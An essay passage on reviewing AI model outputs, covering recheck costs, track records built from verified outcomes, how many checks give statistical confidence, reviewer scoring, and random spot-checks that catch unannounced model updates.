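The extra work of rechecking is manageable if the first review is already thorough. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per output, reviewing 1,000 outputs takes 1,500 expert days. If each recheck takes twice as long, 100 rechecks add 300 days, or 20%.

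### Letting records set the amount of checking

Rechecks also build a record that can determine how closely reviewers need to examine later outputs of the same kind. This record should include only verified outcomes, not the panel's first verdicts. If reviewers mark down unconventional work and those verdicts lower a model's standing, their bias also affects how its later outputs are reviewed, much as a scientist's record carries over the decisions of earlier grant panels.

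To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of a model's accepted outputs are wrong, a team needs about 300 checks in a row without an error, and the developer may replace the model before the team finishes them. The team can save some effort by testing each new version on tasks whose answers it has already verified, as Li and colleagues did with Euclid. A new version that does well on these could start with somewhat lighter checking, though the old tasks don't show how it behaves on new kinds of problem. An output of a kind that the model has never produced before has no track record and should get the fullest check available.

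Individual reviewers' records would be valuable too, since they could show whose lone support tends to be right, but they build up even more slowly. If 20 people did the reviewing and 100 rechecks find four mistaken rejections, most reviewers will have no known mistakes, and the few who do may just have been unlucky in the draw. The team can keep the scores but avoid ranking its reviewers until it has enough cases.

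A team should keep checking a random share of the outputs it accepts and rejects, however good the model's record becomes. If the team rechecks 5% of accepted outputs and an unannounced update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, it will find on average one error per 400 accepted outputs, up from one per 2,000. A team that accepts 100 outputs a month would wait four months on average to find an error after the update. Rechecking 25% would shorten the wait to less than a month. The share to recheck should therefore depend less on the model's past record than on how much damage a wrong output could do before anyone notices.
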